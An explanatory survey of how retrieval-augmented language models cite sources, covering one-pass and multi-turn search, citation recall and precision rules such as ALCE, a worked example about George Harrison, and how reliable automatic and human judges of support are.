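# Citation recall and precision in retrieval-augmented generation, and why they fall when retrieval happens over many turns

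## How language models answer from retrieved sources and cite them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search component has fetched for that question. Without retrieval, the model answers from its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. Parameters are hard to update, and a reader cannot look up where in them an answer came from. In RAG, the search component takes a query and returns passages, each with an identifier. The model then writes an answer with citations, usually passage numbers in square brackets, that link sentences to their sources so that readers can check them.

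Researchers use two scores to measure how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they accompany. A claim here is a sentence, or part of one, that someone can check against a source. A source supports a claim if a person reading only that source would accept the claim.

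Several research groups have argued that citations get worse when a model searches many times before it answers, because it is harder to track which source supports which claim. Judging that argument requires knowing what is in the model's context as it writes, which varies a good deal between types of system.

### One-pass retrieval

In one-pass retrieval, the system fetches documents once, before the model writes anything. The term RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of at most 100 words. Their retriever converts the question x and each passage z into vectors, q(x) and d(z), and gives a passage a probability that grows with the inner product of the two:

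p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The system keeps the few passages with the highest retrieval probability (five or ten in training). A second model, the generator, takes as input the question together with one passage at a time, and the system averages its predictions, weighting each passage by its retrieval probability. In one variant, the passages' weights can change from word to word. When that variant generated a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage had a high weight at the word "Sun" in *The Sun Also Rises*, and a different passage had the most weight at *A Farewell to Arms*.

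Those weights are a crude form of provenance, the record of which source a piece of information came from. But they did not appear in the answer, and Lewis and colleagues listed provenance among the open problems of language models. Later systems place all the passages in a single prompt and instruct the model to write the citation markers itself.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this task in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The model receives a question and must return a series of statements, each citing up to three passages. One example question is "When did US break away from England?" In the one-pass version, the prompt contains an instruction to write an accurate and concise answer, two worked examples, three numbered documents titled "American Decolonization", "Decolonization" and "American Revolution", and then the question. The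 model writes a sentence about the first step towards independence, citing documents 1 and 2, and another about the Treaty of Paris, citing document 3.

The model has little to keep track of, because all three documents stay in its context while it writes the answer, and it cites one by copying a single digit. It can still make mistakes, such as also citing document 2 for a sentence that only document 1 supports.

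Citation markers also vary in what they lead to. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages partly because people can verify them more easily than the entire web pages that commercial chatbots cited at the time. Some current systems store more than a number with each citation. In the sample output in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, a sentence giving Claude Shannon's date and place of birth comes with the source page's address and title and the cited text.

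*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to add citations. In generation-time citation, the model writes the text and the citation markers together. In post-hoc citation, the system first drafts the answer, then adds or checks citations in a second pass. A post-hoc citation can point to a source that supports the claim even if the model never relied on that source when it wrote the sentence.

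### Multi-turn search

In one-pass retrieval, the model has only what the first query found. In multi-turn search, the model searches, reads, and searches again before it answers. A search turn is one query or page visit, together with its result.

Gao and colleagues applied a simple version of this process to the same question about American independence. The model starts with only the instruction and the question. At each step it can search, write a sentence or stop. Each search returns only the best match among 100 passages the retriever has already selected for the question.

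| Step | What the model writes | Passage in view as it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search for "Declaration of Independence" | None |
| 2 | A sentence on independence, citing document 1 | Document 1 |
| 3 | A search for "Treaty of Paris" | None |
| 4 | A sentence on the treaty, citing document 3 | Document 3 |
| 5 | The signal to end | None |

The system deletes each passage after one use because the main model in these experiments had room for only about five. At step 4, the model's context still contains its own first sentence, including the citation marker, but no longer contains document 1, so the model can't detect a slight inaccuracy in that sentence. However, having only one passage in context at a time makes the model unlikely to cite the wrong one.

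Newer systems have room for much more, and many of them keep what they find. *AgentIR* (2026) formalises the process as a history that grows with every turn:

H_t = (τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_t, a_t, o_t)

Here τ is the model's written reasoning, a is its action (normally a search query) and o is what the search returned. The model produces each new piece of reasoning and each new action from the whole history so far, so by the tenth turn it is working from nine earlier sets of search results and nine earlier pieces of its own reasoning.

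This loop is the core of a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long cited report. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) describes an open agent with four actions: think, call a search tool, answer, and cite. The system adds every output and search result to the context, the text the model works from. The model cites a source by wrapping a claim in a tag that contains the identifier of a snippet, a short extract from the source.

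In one of their published traces, the user asks how "narrow" and "broad" approaches to reporting on corporate social responsibility differ in their scope and in the stakeholders they address. The model writes a plan and runs a web search. The first result, with the identifier d7607bb2-0, contains the title and address of a journal article and one sentence from it. According to that sentence, the choice between a narrow and a broad approach depends, among other things, on normative views about the intended scope and target audience. The model writes notes on several of the results, searches for a standard on stakeholder engagement, and then searches for a comparison of two reporting frameworks. Each search returns a new batch of snippets with a new eight-character code.

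When the model begins its answer, its context holds the question, three batches of snippets and several rounds of notes. The notes paraphrase the snippets, so some information appears twice, once in the source's wording and once in the model's. The answer draws on at least ten snippets.

The answer cites d7607bb2-0 more than once. The first time, the claim stays close to the original sentence. Further down, the answer cites it for the claims that a narrow approach goes with a narrower target audience and that a broad approach "targets a broader audience". The identifier is correct each time, but the original sentence does not link either approach to an audience of any particular size. Many readers would find the inference reasonable, but a strict one would not accept it from that sentence alone. We cannot tell from a single trace whether repeated searching led the model to go beyond the source,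 because the snippet was in the context throughout and a one-pass system could have made the same inference.

When a model searches several times, a full record of provenance would include both the source and the point in the search at which it turned up. *STAMP* (2026), a method for training search agents, traces each cited document back to the action that first exposed it.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to an open search service between June and December 2025. Nearly half of the sessions had only one query, and about 90% of the rest had ten or fewer. In one session, the agent searched for Napoleon's campaigns in general, narrowed the query to Italy in 1796, broadened it again, and then narrowed it to the Egyptian expedition. Agents that write long reports can run far more than ten searches.

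### When several agents share the work

Many deep research systems divide the job between several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and context. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the roles that open systems tend to share. A searcher compresses retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The agent that writes the final text may therefore be working from notes on a summary of a page, and it can cite the page correctly only if the searcher and the researcher both kept the page's identifier.

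Anthropic's research system deliberately compresses what it retrieves. Subagents explore different aspects of a question in parallel and condense what they find for a lead agent. "The essence of search is compression", Anthropic wrote in an article about the system that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in June 2025. The system also has a separate subagent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

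### Search turns and conversation turns

In this literature, "multi-turn" can also refer to conversation turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. A single conversation turn can contain no search turns or dozens of them. Anthropic says its web search tool can run several searches within one request before the model gives its cited response.

In a conversation, the meaning of a message can depend on earlier turns. If the user who asked about American independence follows up with "And when did the war end?", those words alone don't tell a search engine which war is meant. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with retrieval, handles such messages by having a model rewrite them as standalone questions before the search. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the evidence for an answer becomes available across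 separate turns and the model has to combine it.

Old material accumulates in the context both during a conversation and when an agent runs its own searches. But a user in a conversation can change the subject, add conditions or refer back to something vaguely, whereas an agent is usually still working on one fixed request. A finding about conversational turns therefore may not apply to search turns, or the reverse. The argument about citations mainly concerns search turns.

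### The argument

Put as a chain, the argument goes like this:

1. More search turns bring more sources into the context, and more occasions on which a model rewrites what it has found.
2. With more sources and more rewriting, the link between a claim and its source is easier to lose.
3. Citation recall and citation precision therefore fall.

If a summary drops an identifier, the claim appears in the report without a source, which lowers recall. If the model attaches the wrong identifier, the claim is unsupported and the citation is useless, which lowers both recall and precision.

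Researchers differ on what causes errors in the second step. Hirsch and colleagues stress rewriting, because content and citations can both get corrupted as information passes between agents, as in a game of telephone. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) stress "information overload", suggesting that a model drawing on more retrieved passages spreads its attention more thinly and is more likely to mix up facts from different sources. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) emphasizes missing records, warning that without explicit tracking a search in several steps can collapse into a series of "untraceable search resets". If rewriting is the cause, errors should appear at summaries and handovers even when there are few sources, whereas overload should produce errors in a single model that has every source in full view.

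Each step in this explanation needs testing and could prove weak. More turns do not always bring many more sources. In the logs that Ning and colleagues studied, about a third of follow-up queries nearly repeated the previous one, and the results of those pairs overlapped by 78% on average. Software can also keep track of sources as material accumulates, by storing an identifier with every passage and carrying it through to the end. A longer search may even find a page that supports a claim better than anything the first query found, which would raise the scores.

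Agents may well search longer on harder questions, so when a report based on many searches has poor citations, the difficulty of the question might be the cause. The most informative experiments keep the model and the questions the same and change only how much the model may search.

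## Citation recall and citation precision, with a worked example

Research groups calculate citation recall and precision in several ways, and the choice can change a result considerably. The short answer worked through below has a citation precision of 0.33 under one published rule and 0.75 under another. Anyone testing whether long searches make citations worse has to know which rule produced the numbers.

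### The "according to" test

The scores use a definition of support called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is attributable to a set of source passages P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s".

In the main example, P is a Wikipedia paragraph about George Harrison. It gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his solo album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, even though the reader has to calculate his age from the two dates.

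The statement must also make sense by itself. Annotators can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when this was, so they fill in the missing details from the conversation before comparing the statement with the source.

How much reasoning a reader may add is less clear. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" allows strict and lenient annotators to disagree about whether the source supports the claim.

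AIS measures whether a statement is supported by its source, not whether it is true. A false statement passes if it accurately reports a mistaken source, and a true statement fails if its source is irrelevant.

### From a human audit to an automatic benchmark

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) turned this test into citation recall and citation precision in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote cited answers in early 2023 (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and had 34 people check the results.

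The annotators first set aside sentences that made no claim about the outside world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" All other sentences needed a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Recall was the share of these sentences whose citations, taken together, fully supported them.

For precision, the annotators marked each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation that gave full support always counted. One that gave partial support counted only if the sentence's citations together fully supported the sentence and none did so alone. Suppose a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling, and each of its two sources mentions a different one. Both citations count, because Liu and colleagues did not want to penalise a system for combining sources.

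Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. YouChat's recall was 11.1%, compared with 68.7% for perplexity.ai. These figures describe products from early 2023 and are out of date, but the definitions are still in use.

Human checking is slow and expensive. For their benchmark, ALCE, Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a language model trained to judge entailment, whose verdicts mostly agreed with those of human raters. The model takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis, and 0 if it does not. Write this as φ(premise, hypothesis). For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C, the rules are:

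- **Recall.** The sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
- **Irrelevance.** A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, it does not support the sentence alone, and the remaining citations still do.
- **Precision.** A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

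Recall for the whole answer is the average over its sentences, and precision is the average over its citations. Citation F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The precision rule has to include recall because a citation counts as irrelevant only if the remaining citations still support the sentence. If a sentence has no support at all, none of its citations can count as irrelevant, so without the recall condition they would all score 1.

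If two passages each fully support a sentence, ALCE counts both citations as precise, so it does not require the smallest possible set of citations. Gao and colleagues allowed this because human writers often cite extra sources to be more convincing, and readers may welcome them for important claims, such as medical advice.

### Scoring a five-sentence answer

Here is an invented answer about George Harrison, with five retrieved passages. Passage A says that Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles and made his solo debut with *Wonderwall Music*. Passage B gives Harrison's date of birth, and passage C gives the album's release date. Passage D is a history of the electric guitar that does not mention Harrison. Passage E lists Harrison's albums.

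| Sentence | Cites | Do the citations support it? | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | A | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Harrison was 25 when it came out. | B, C | Only together | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 3. Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. | A, D | A is enough, D adds nothing | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 4. Harrison also produced films. | E | No | 0 | 0 of 1 |
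| 5. Harrison died in November 2001. | None | No citation | 0 | None |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. Four of the six citations are precise, so precision is 4/6, or about 0.67. F1 is about 0.63.

In sentence 2, neither B nor C is enough alone, but removing either would leave the sentence unsupported, so both citations are precise. In sentence 3, D does not support the sentence, and A supports it without D, so D is irrelevant. The citation to E is imprecise because sentence 4 has a recall of 0.

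All five sentences are true, but the answer loses marks because a reader could not confirm the last two from the passages it cites, and because the citation to D adds nothing to sentence 3.

Some researchers count claims instead of citations. Under this approach, which can be called the strict claim-level rule, precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of cited claims, and a claim counts as supported only if its sources support all of it. In the example, four sentences have citations and three of those pass, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. This is higher than the ALCE score because the strict rule doesn't penalize the useless citation to D.

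*ReportBench* (2025), a benchmark that gives research agents academic survey tasks, uses a rule of this kind, called "match rate". OpenAI's Deep Research had a match rate of 78.87%, with an average of 88.2 cited statements per report. Its reports also averaged 38.9 uncited statements, which the match rate excludes. If all of those needed citations, recall would be about 55%.

### Extra sources and partial support

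Suppose the model finds another page, F, with Harrison's date of birth, and cites it in sentence 2 alongside B and C. A reader would probably consider the sentence slightly better sourced.

ALCE's precision for the whole answer falls from 4/6 to 3/7, or 0.43. B does not support the sentence alone, and C and F together support it without B, so B is now irrelevant. F is irrelevant for the same reason, which leaves only C as precise. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues used, B, C and F all count because each gives partial support, so precision rises to 5/7.

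Gao and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Their entailment model could not recognise partial support, and asking ChatGPT to do so gave poor results.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the problem matters in practice. Under its definition, a citation is relevant if it supports the sentence alone, or if adding it to an insufficient subset of the other citations makes that subset sufficient. B and F both pass this test because either one, combined with C, supports the sentence.

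They then scored the same answers under both sets of rules. On ELI5, a set of mostly "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, the precision of GPT-3.5 was 24.87% under ALCE's rules and 47.24% under the looser ones. This moved it from last to third in precision among the seven models prompted with examples. Qian and colleagues did not judge either version better, because some readers want few citations and others want complete ones.

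*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives partial credit for partial support. Models answer questions about long texts, and GPT-4o scores each sentence's recall as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A citation counts as precise if it supports at least some key point in the sentence. If passage D had mentioned that Harrison played the guitar, it would be a precise citation here but still irrelevant under ALCE's rules.

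### Sentences without citations

Researchers agree less on how to treat uncited sentences. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the outside world. Qian and colleagues thought this too strict for common knowledge, such as that humans can walk but cannot fly, and for sentences that only introduce what comes next.

They solved this by joining all the retrieved passages and checking whether the combined text entails the uncited sentence. If it does not, the sentence drops out of the calculation. In the example, none of the passages mentions Harrison's death, so sentence 5 drops out and recall rises from 3/5 to 3/4. As an odd side effect, an invented fact with no citation would also drop out, whereas an uncited sentence that the passages support stays in and scores 0.

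Zhang and colleagues instead added a step to decide whether an uncited sentence needs a citation. GPT-4o reads the sentence along with the question and the full response. If the sentence is an opening, a transition, a summary or reasoning based on earlier parts of the response, it needs no citation and gets a recall score of 1. Any other uncited sentence gets 0.

An exempt sentence therefore counts as a success, so linking sentences raise the score. Adding "In summary, Harrison had a varied career" to the example would raise recall from 3/5 to 4/6 under this rule, if the judge classified it as a summary, but would lower recall to 3/6 under ALCE's rules.

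This exemption matters for research reports because their conclusions often combine several earlier findings, and a judge could reasonably treat them as summaries. If a conclusion goes further than the findings allow, the exemption may hide the error.

### Several claims in one sentence

A sentence is a convenient unit, but it can contain more than one claim. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two, and a writer might cite one source after "glass" and another after "plastic". Liu and colleagues noted this problem and left it to later work.

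*ALiiCE* (2024) scores each claim separately. Its software analyses the grammar of the sentence and produces one claim for each group of citations, here "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic". It then applies rules like ALCE's to each claim.

Scoring citations claim by claim corrects a mistake. Suppose the first source mentions both glass and plastic, and the second mentions only plastic. ALCE checks both against the whole sentence and marks the second as irrelevant because the first is enough. But the second source is cited directly after "plastic" and supports that part of the sentence, so claim-by-claim scoring counts it.

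*ALiiCE* applied both methods to the same GPT-3.5 answers on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. All the answers had citations in the middle of sentences. Scoring claim by claim gave lower recall than ALCE (75.4% against 80.4%) but higher precision (74.2% against 67.2%). The grammar software sometimes garbles a claim, though correcting the claims changed the entailment verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. The bigger limitation is that models seldom put citations in the middle of sentences. In one GPT-3.5 set-up, only 8% of the answers to ELI5 questions had mid-sentence citations.

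### Scores for long research reports

Deep research agents cite entire web pages and may cite a hundred of them, so their benchmarks use other measures. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu et al., 2025) tests agents on 100 expert-written research tasks. A judge model extracts each statement along with the URL it cites. If several statements attribute the same fact to the same page, the judge keeps only one. It then reads each cited page to decide whether the page supports the statement.

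*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) writes out the two resulting scores. For each task t, let U_t be the number of unique statement–page pairs, and let N_t be the number of those pairs in which the page supports the statement. With T tasks in total:

citation accuracy = (1/T) × Σ (N_t / U_t)

effective citations = (1/T) × Σ N_t

Citation accuracy is the share of cited documents that support their claims, averaged over tasks. It doesn't measure recall, so an uncited sentence doesn't lower the score. The judge checks each cited page separately. The Harrison example has six pairs of a sentence and a cited page, and only sentence 1 with A and sentence 3 with A pass. B and C fail because neither is enough by itself to show that Harrison was 25. Citation accuracy is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and the answer has two effective citations.

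The table shows precision under four of these rules, before and after the model adds the second source for the birth date.

| Rule | Original answer | With passage F added |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Strict claim-level rule | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Du and colleagues | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Judging pages one at a time counts every claim that needs two sources as two failures. An agent that searches over many turns has more opportunities to combine sources, so its citation accuracy could fall even if it kept perfect track of where everything came from.

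Something like this may have happened in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes a research agent that maps what it has learned and uses the map to look for gaps. When the agent ran on GPT-5, adding the map raised effective citations from 66.06 to 79.65 per report, but citation accuracy fell from 61.15% to 57.55%. The paper attributes the fall mainly to claims that draw on several sources, and reports that an experiment that judged citations jointly confirmed this.

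Some benchmarks define recall differently, as the share of a fixed list of gold passages or documents that an answer cites. If the list for the Harrison question were A, B, C and F, the original answer would have a recall of 3/4, regardless of what its sentences said. *ReportBench* uses such a list alongside its match rate. OpenAI's Deep Research had a recall of 0.033 on it, with about ten references per report. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited more than three times as many references and had a recall of 0.036. These figures measure how much of the expected literature the agents cited, not whether the citations supported the text.

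### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Two papers can use the same rules and still report scores that aren't comparable, because the questions alone make a large difference. Gao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on three datasets with five passages and the same rules. Its citation recall was 73.6% on ASQA, 51.1% on ELI5 and 20.5% on QAMPARI, where each answer is a list and every item counts as a statement.

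The length of a source also affects citation scores, because an entire web page is more likely to contain evidence for a claim than a 100-word passage is.

Citation accuracy across several reports also depends on how the results are combined. Suppose one report has a single citation that holds up and another has 100 citations, of which 50 hold up. Du and colleagues average the accuracy of each report, which here would give 75%. Pooling all the citations gives 51 out of 101, or about 50%.

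F1 has the same problem. For GPT-4o on one set of questions, Zhang and colleagues list a recall of 55.7, a precision of 62.3 and an F1 of 53.4. The harmonic mean of two numbers always lies between them, so an F1 below both must be an average of the F1 scores of individual answers. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates F1 from the average recall and precision. That method would give GPT-4o an F1 of about 58.8.

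Even a close repeat of an experiment can give a different result. Huang, Feng and colleagues also ran ChatGPT on ASQA with ALCE's measures and found a precision of 69.69%, against 72.5% in the original paper. A new method's two-point gain over the older figure would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

The gaps can be much larger for research agents. *A Tale of Two Graphs* rescored commercial systems' reports from DeepResearch Bench so that one judge model had assessed all of them. Gemini's agent fell from 81.44% citation accuracy in the original benchmark to 72.11%, and from 111.21 effective citations per report to 53.38. It had been ahead of OpenAI's agent on accuracy and was now slightly behind. Combining scores from the two papers could therefore give a misleading ranking.

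### Raising a score without better sourcing

The easiest way to improve a citation score is to write less. If the Harrison answer left out sentences 4 and 5, recall would go from 3/5 to 3/3 and precision from 4/6 to 4/5. F1 would rise from 0.63 to 0.89, although the model would have found no new evidence and the reader would have lost two true facts.

Changing the punctuation can also raise recall. If sentences 4 and 5 are joined into "Harrison also produced films and died in November 2001", with the same useless citation to E, only one sentence fails instead of two, so recall becomes 3/4 and F1 about 0.71.

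Copying a source scores even higher. When Gao and colleagues returned the top search result word for word, with a citation to itself, recall and precision were both 99.4%. Returning only its first two sentences gave 98.7% for both. To guard against this, ALCE also measures qualities other than citation. The full passage scored 20.8 for fluency, against 66.6 for ChatGPT's normal answers. The two-sentence version was fluent but included only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

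Real products showed a milder form of the same behaviour. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, engines whose wording was closer to their sources tended to have higher precision. Precision was also negatively correlated with how useful people found the answers (−0.96), though across only four engines. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness rating. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that its citations supported but that did not answer the question.

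A model can also cite too much text. Attaching a long passage to every sentence makes it more likely that the passage contains the supporting text. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the average length of the cited text. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about six sentences, which is a lot for a reader to search.

Counting effective citations rewards volume instead of brevity. In tests by Du and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool had a citation accuracy of 94.04% but only 9.78 effective citations, while Gemini's agent was less accurate but had more than eleven times as many. An agent can raise the count by adding easy facts that nobody asked for, or by citing several pages for the same fact, since the judge merges repeated statements only when they cite the same page.

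These weaknesses matter more when developers train models on the scores, as Huang, Hu and colleagues did with ALCE's recall and precision in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). The weaknesses also complicate comparisons between short and long searches. An agent that searches for longer may find more to write about, and a longer report has more claims that can fail. If its citation accuracy is lower, researchers have to rule out the number and difficulty of the claims as causes before attributing the drop to lost provenance.

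## How support is judged and how reliable the scores are

Citation recall and precision both depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a source supports a claim. Software first has to split the answer into claims, match each claim to its citations and get the sources' text. A mistake at any step can make a good citation look bad or hide a bad one.

Some of these mistakes become more common as an agent uses more sources. These matter most here because they could make citations appear to get worse in long searches when they have not.

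### Splitting the answer and matching its citations

ALCE splits an answer into sentences and judges each one alone, so the judge can lack context it needs. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", where nothing in the sentence shows that "it" means Newton's first law. Their own method puts the whole answer in the prompt. Extra context does not always help, though. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on *AttributionBench*, a collection of claims and evidence from seven datasets, and its verdicts did not improve when the prompt also included the question and the full answer.

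The software also has to set aside sentences that need no source. Xu and colleagues' annotators traced 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. Only statements traced to the retrieved passages received a citation rating.

Whether exempt sentences count can change which model scores highest. Under the LongCite rules, which give exempt sentences full marks, proprietary models scored lower than models that Zhang and colleagues had trained to cite. When Xu and colleagues left exempt sentences out, one of those trained models scored 0.564 out of 1, against 0.898 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues suspect that the full marks had inflated the scores of long answers.

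Matching citations to claims has produced a large error in at least one case. *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (Akarsu and Özdemir, 2026) compared five retrieval systems on questions about aerospace requirements, where each requirement links to others. One system, GraphRAG, starts with ordinary search results and follows the links to related requirements. The paper reported that GraphRAG cited 11 to 15 sources per answer with a precision of only 0.12 to 0.23, measured against a list of correct sources.

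*A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) is a later, expanded version of the study. It reports the same numbers but describes them as the count and precision of the passages GraphRAG *retrieved*. When the team extracted the identifiers from the answers themselves, GraphRAG cited only 3.4 to 5.0 sources on average, with a precision of 0.48 to 0.65, and moved from last place to first or joint first.

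An agent that searches many times retrieves far more than it cites. Counting everything it retrieves as a citation would therefore make precision look lower than it is, and the error could grow with every search.

### Obtaining the source text

The judge can check whether a claim follows from the text the agent saw during its search, or use a fresh copy of the cited page to check whether a reader who clicks the link can confirm the claim.

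A citation can get different verdicts when judged against the stored text and against the full page. In the DR Tulu trace described earlier, the agent saw one sentence of a journal article, and that sentence did not contain the claim that a broad approach to reporting "targets a broader audience". The full article might contain it, in which case the citation would fail against the stored text but pass against the page.

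Onweller and colleagues fetch the cited pages, which is closer to what a reader would do but brings problems of its own:

- **Paywalls.** The agent's search tool may have had access to an article that the scoring software can't open. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, counted a link as accessible if the server returned the status code 200, and 98.4% of links passed. But a server can return that code with a login form, and a judge that receives only the form will probably mark the claim as unsupported.
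- **Changed pages.** A news site may correct a story between the search and the scoring. The new version can remove evidence the agent relied on, or add evidence it never saw.
- **Truncation.** Software often cuts long pages to fit a limit. If the evidence is in a table near the end of a long PDF, the judge never sees it. With scientific papers, the software may obtain only the abstract.

Human labels can have a similar problem. Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 26.8% of them to the annotators having seen the whole web page when the model had only an extract.

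Judges may not mention that the evidence they are given is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test in which judges used a publisher's record of replacements to check whether cited documents were still in force. When entries were missing from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated documents than with the texts alone, usually without mentioning the gaps. When a label warned that the record had gaps or had not been checked, three of the four judges went back to relying mostly on the texts, and raised nearly as many false alarms as with the texts alone. A similar label on a truncated page might help, but the test involved a different task.

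The safest approach is to save the page's text during the search and also fetch the page again later. If a claim passes on the saved copy but fails on the new one, the agent probably did not make the mistake.

### Entailment classifiers and language-model judges

The entailment model in ALCE is TRUE, a classifier with 11 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on six datasets of paired texts, and it outputs only 1 or 0. A language-model judge follows written instructions, so it can use labels such as "partial support" and output an explanation with the label.

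Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's labels with human labels on answers from three systems. The labels matched 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. ALCE flagged 82.3% of the sentences that lacked full support, and people agreed with 84.2% of those flags. It did worse on irrelevant citations, flagging 75.6% of them, and people agreed with only 66.1% of those flags.

Many of these false alarms come from partial support, which people usually accept but the classifier cannot detect. The extra source for George Harrison's date of birth in the worked example would be one.

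ALCE's average scores matched human scores much more closely than its individual verdicts matched human verdicts. For ChatGPT on ELI5, recall was 50.8% when judged by people and 52.8% when measured with ALCE, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancelled out. These errors cancel out less when a system uses the judge to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 points when measured with ALCE but by 4.6 points when judged by people.

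Using a larger model did not make judging reliable in early tests. Li and colleagues scored judges by how well they identified both supported and unsupported claims. Without further training, TRUE averaged 72.2 out of 100 on four of their datasets. GPT-4 scored 67.2, or 73.3 if it reasoned step by step first. TRUE scored slightly higher on the other three datasets. About two thirds of the GPT-3.5 errors they examined came from overlooking details or failing to make simple inferences.

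*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports a better result for GPT-4, about 85% accuracy. But the answers GPT-4 judged came from Microsoft's New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4, and the researchers warned that this could have biased the result.

### Later tests against human labels

For CiteEval, people rated each statement's citations from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues then measured how closely automatic scores correlated with those ratings on 1,000 answers. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

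| Score | Judge | Correlation for statements | Correlation for whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE recall | TRUE | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| LongCite recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval's own score | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

Using GPT-4o as the judge does not explain all of the improvement, because LongCite's precision score also uses GPT-4o and its correlation with the raters' judgments of whole answers was −0.043. The raters also considered whether a citation was redundant and whether a more credible source was available, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong about support.

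The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of evaluations for search technology. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support. They agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. The human assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o.

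On a second set of topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may have occurred because assessors deferred to the model.

The human labels were sometimes wrong too. An independent person reassessed 537 of the disagreements and, for the first set of topics, agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. In one case, the assessor had marked "no support" for a claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages as 19. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence. GPT-4o and the assessors still ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, so a judge can be useful for comparing systems even if many of its individual verdicts are doubtful.

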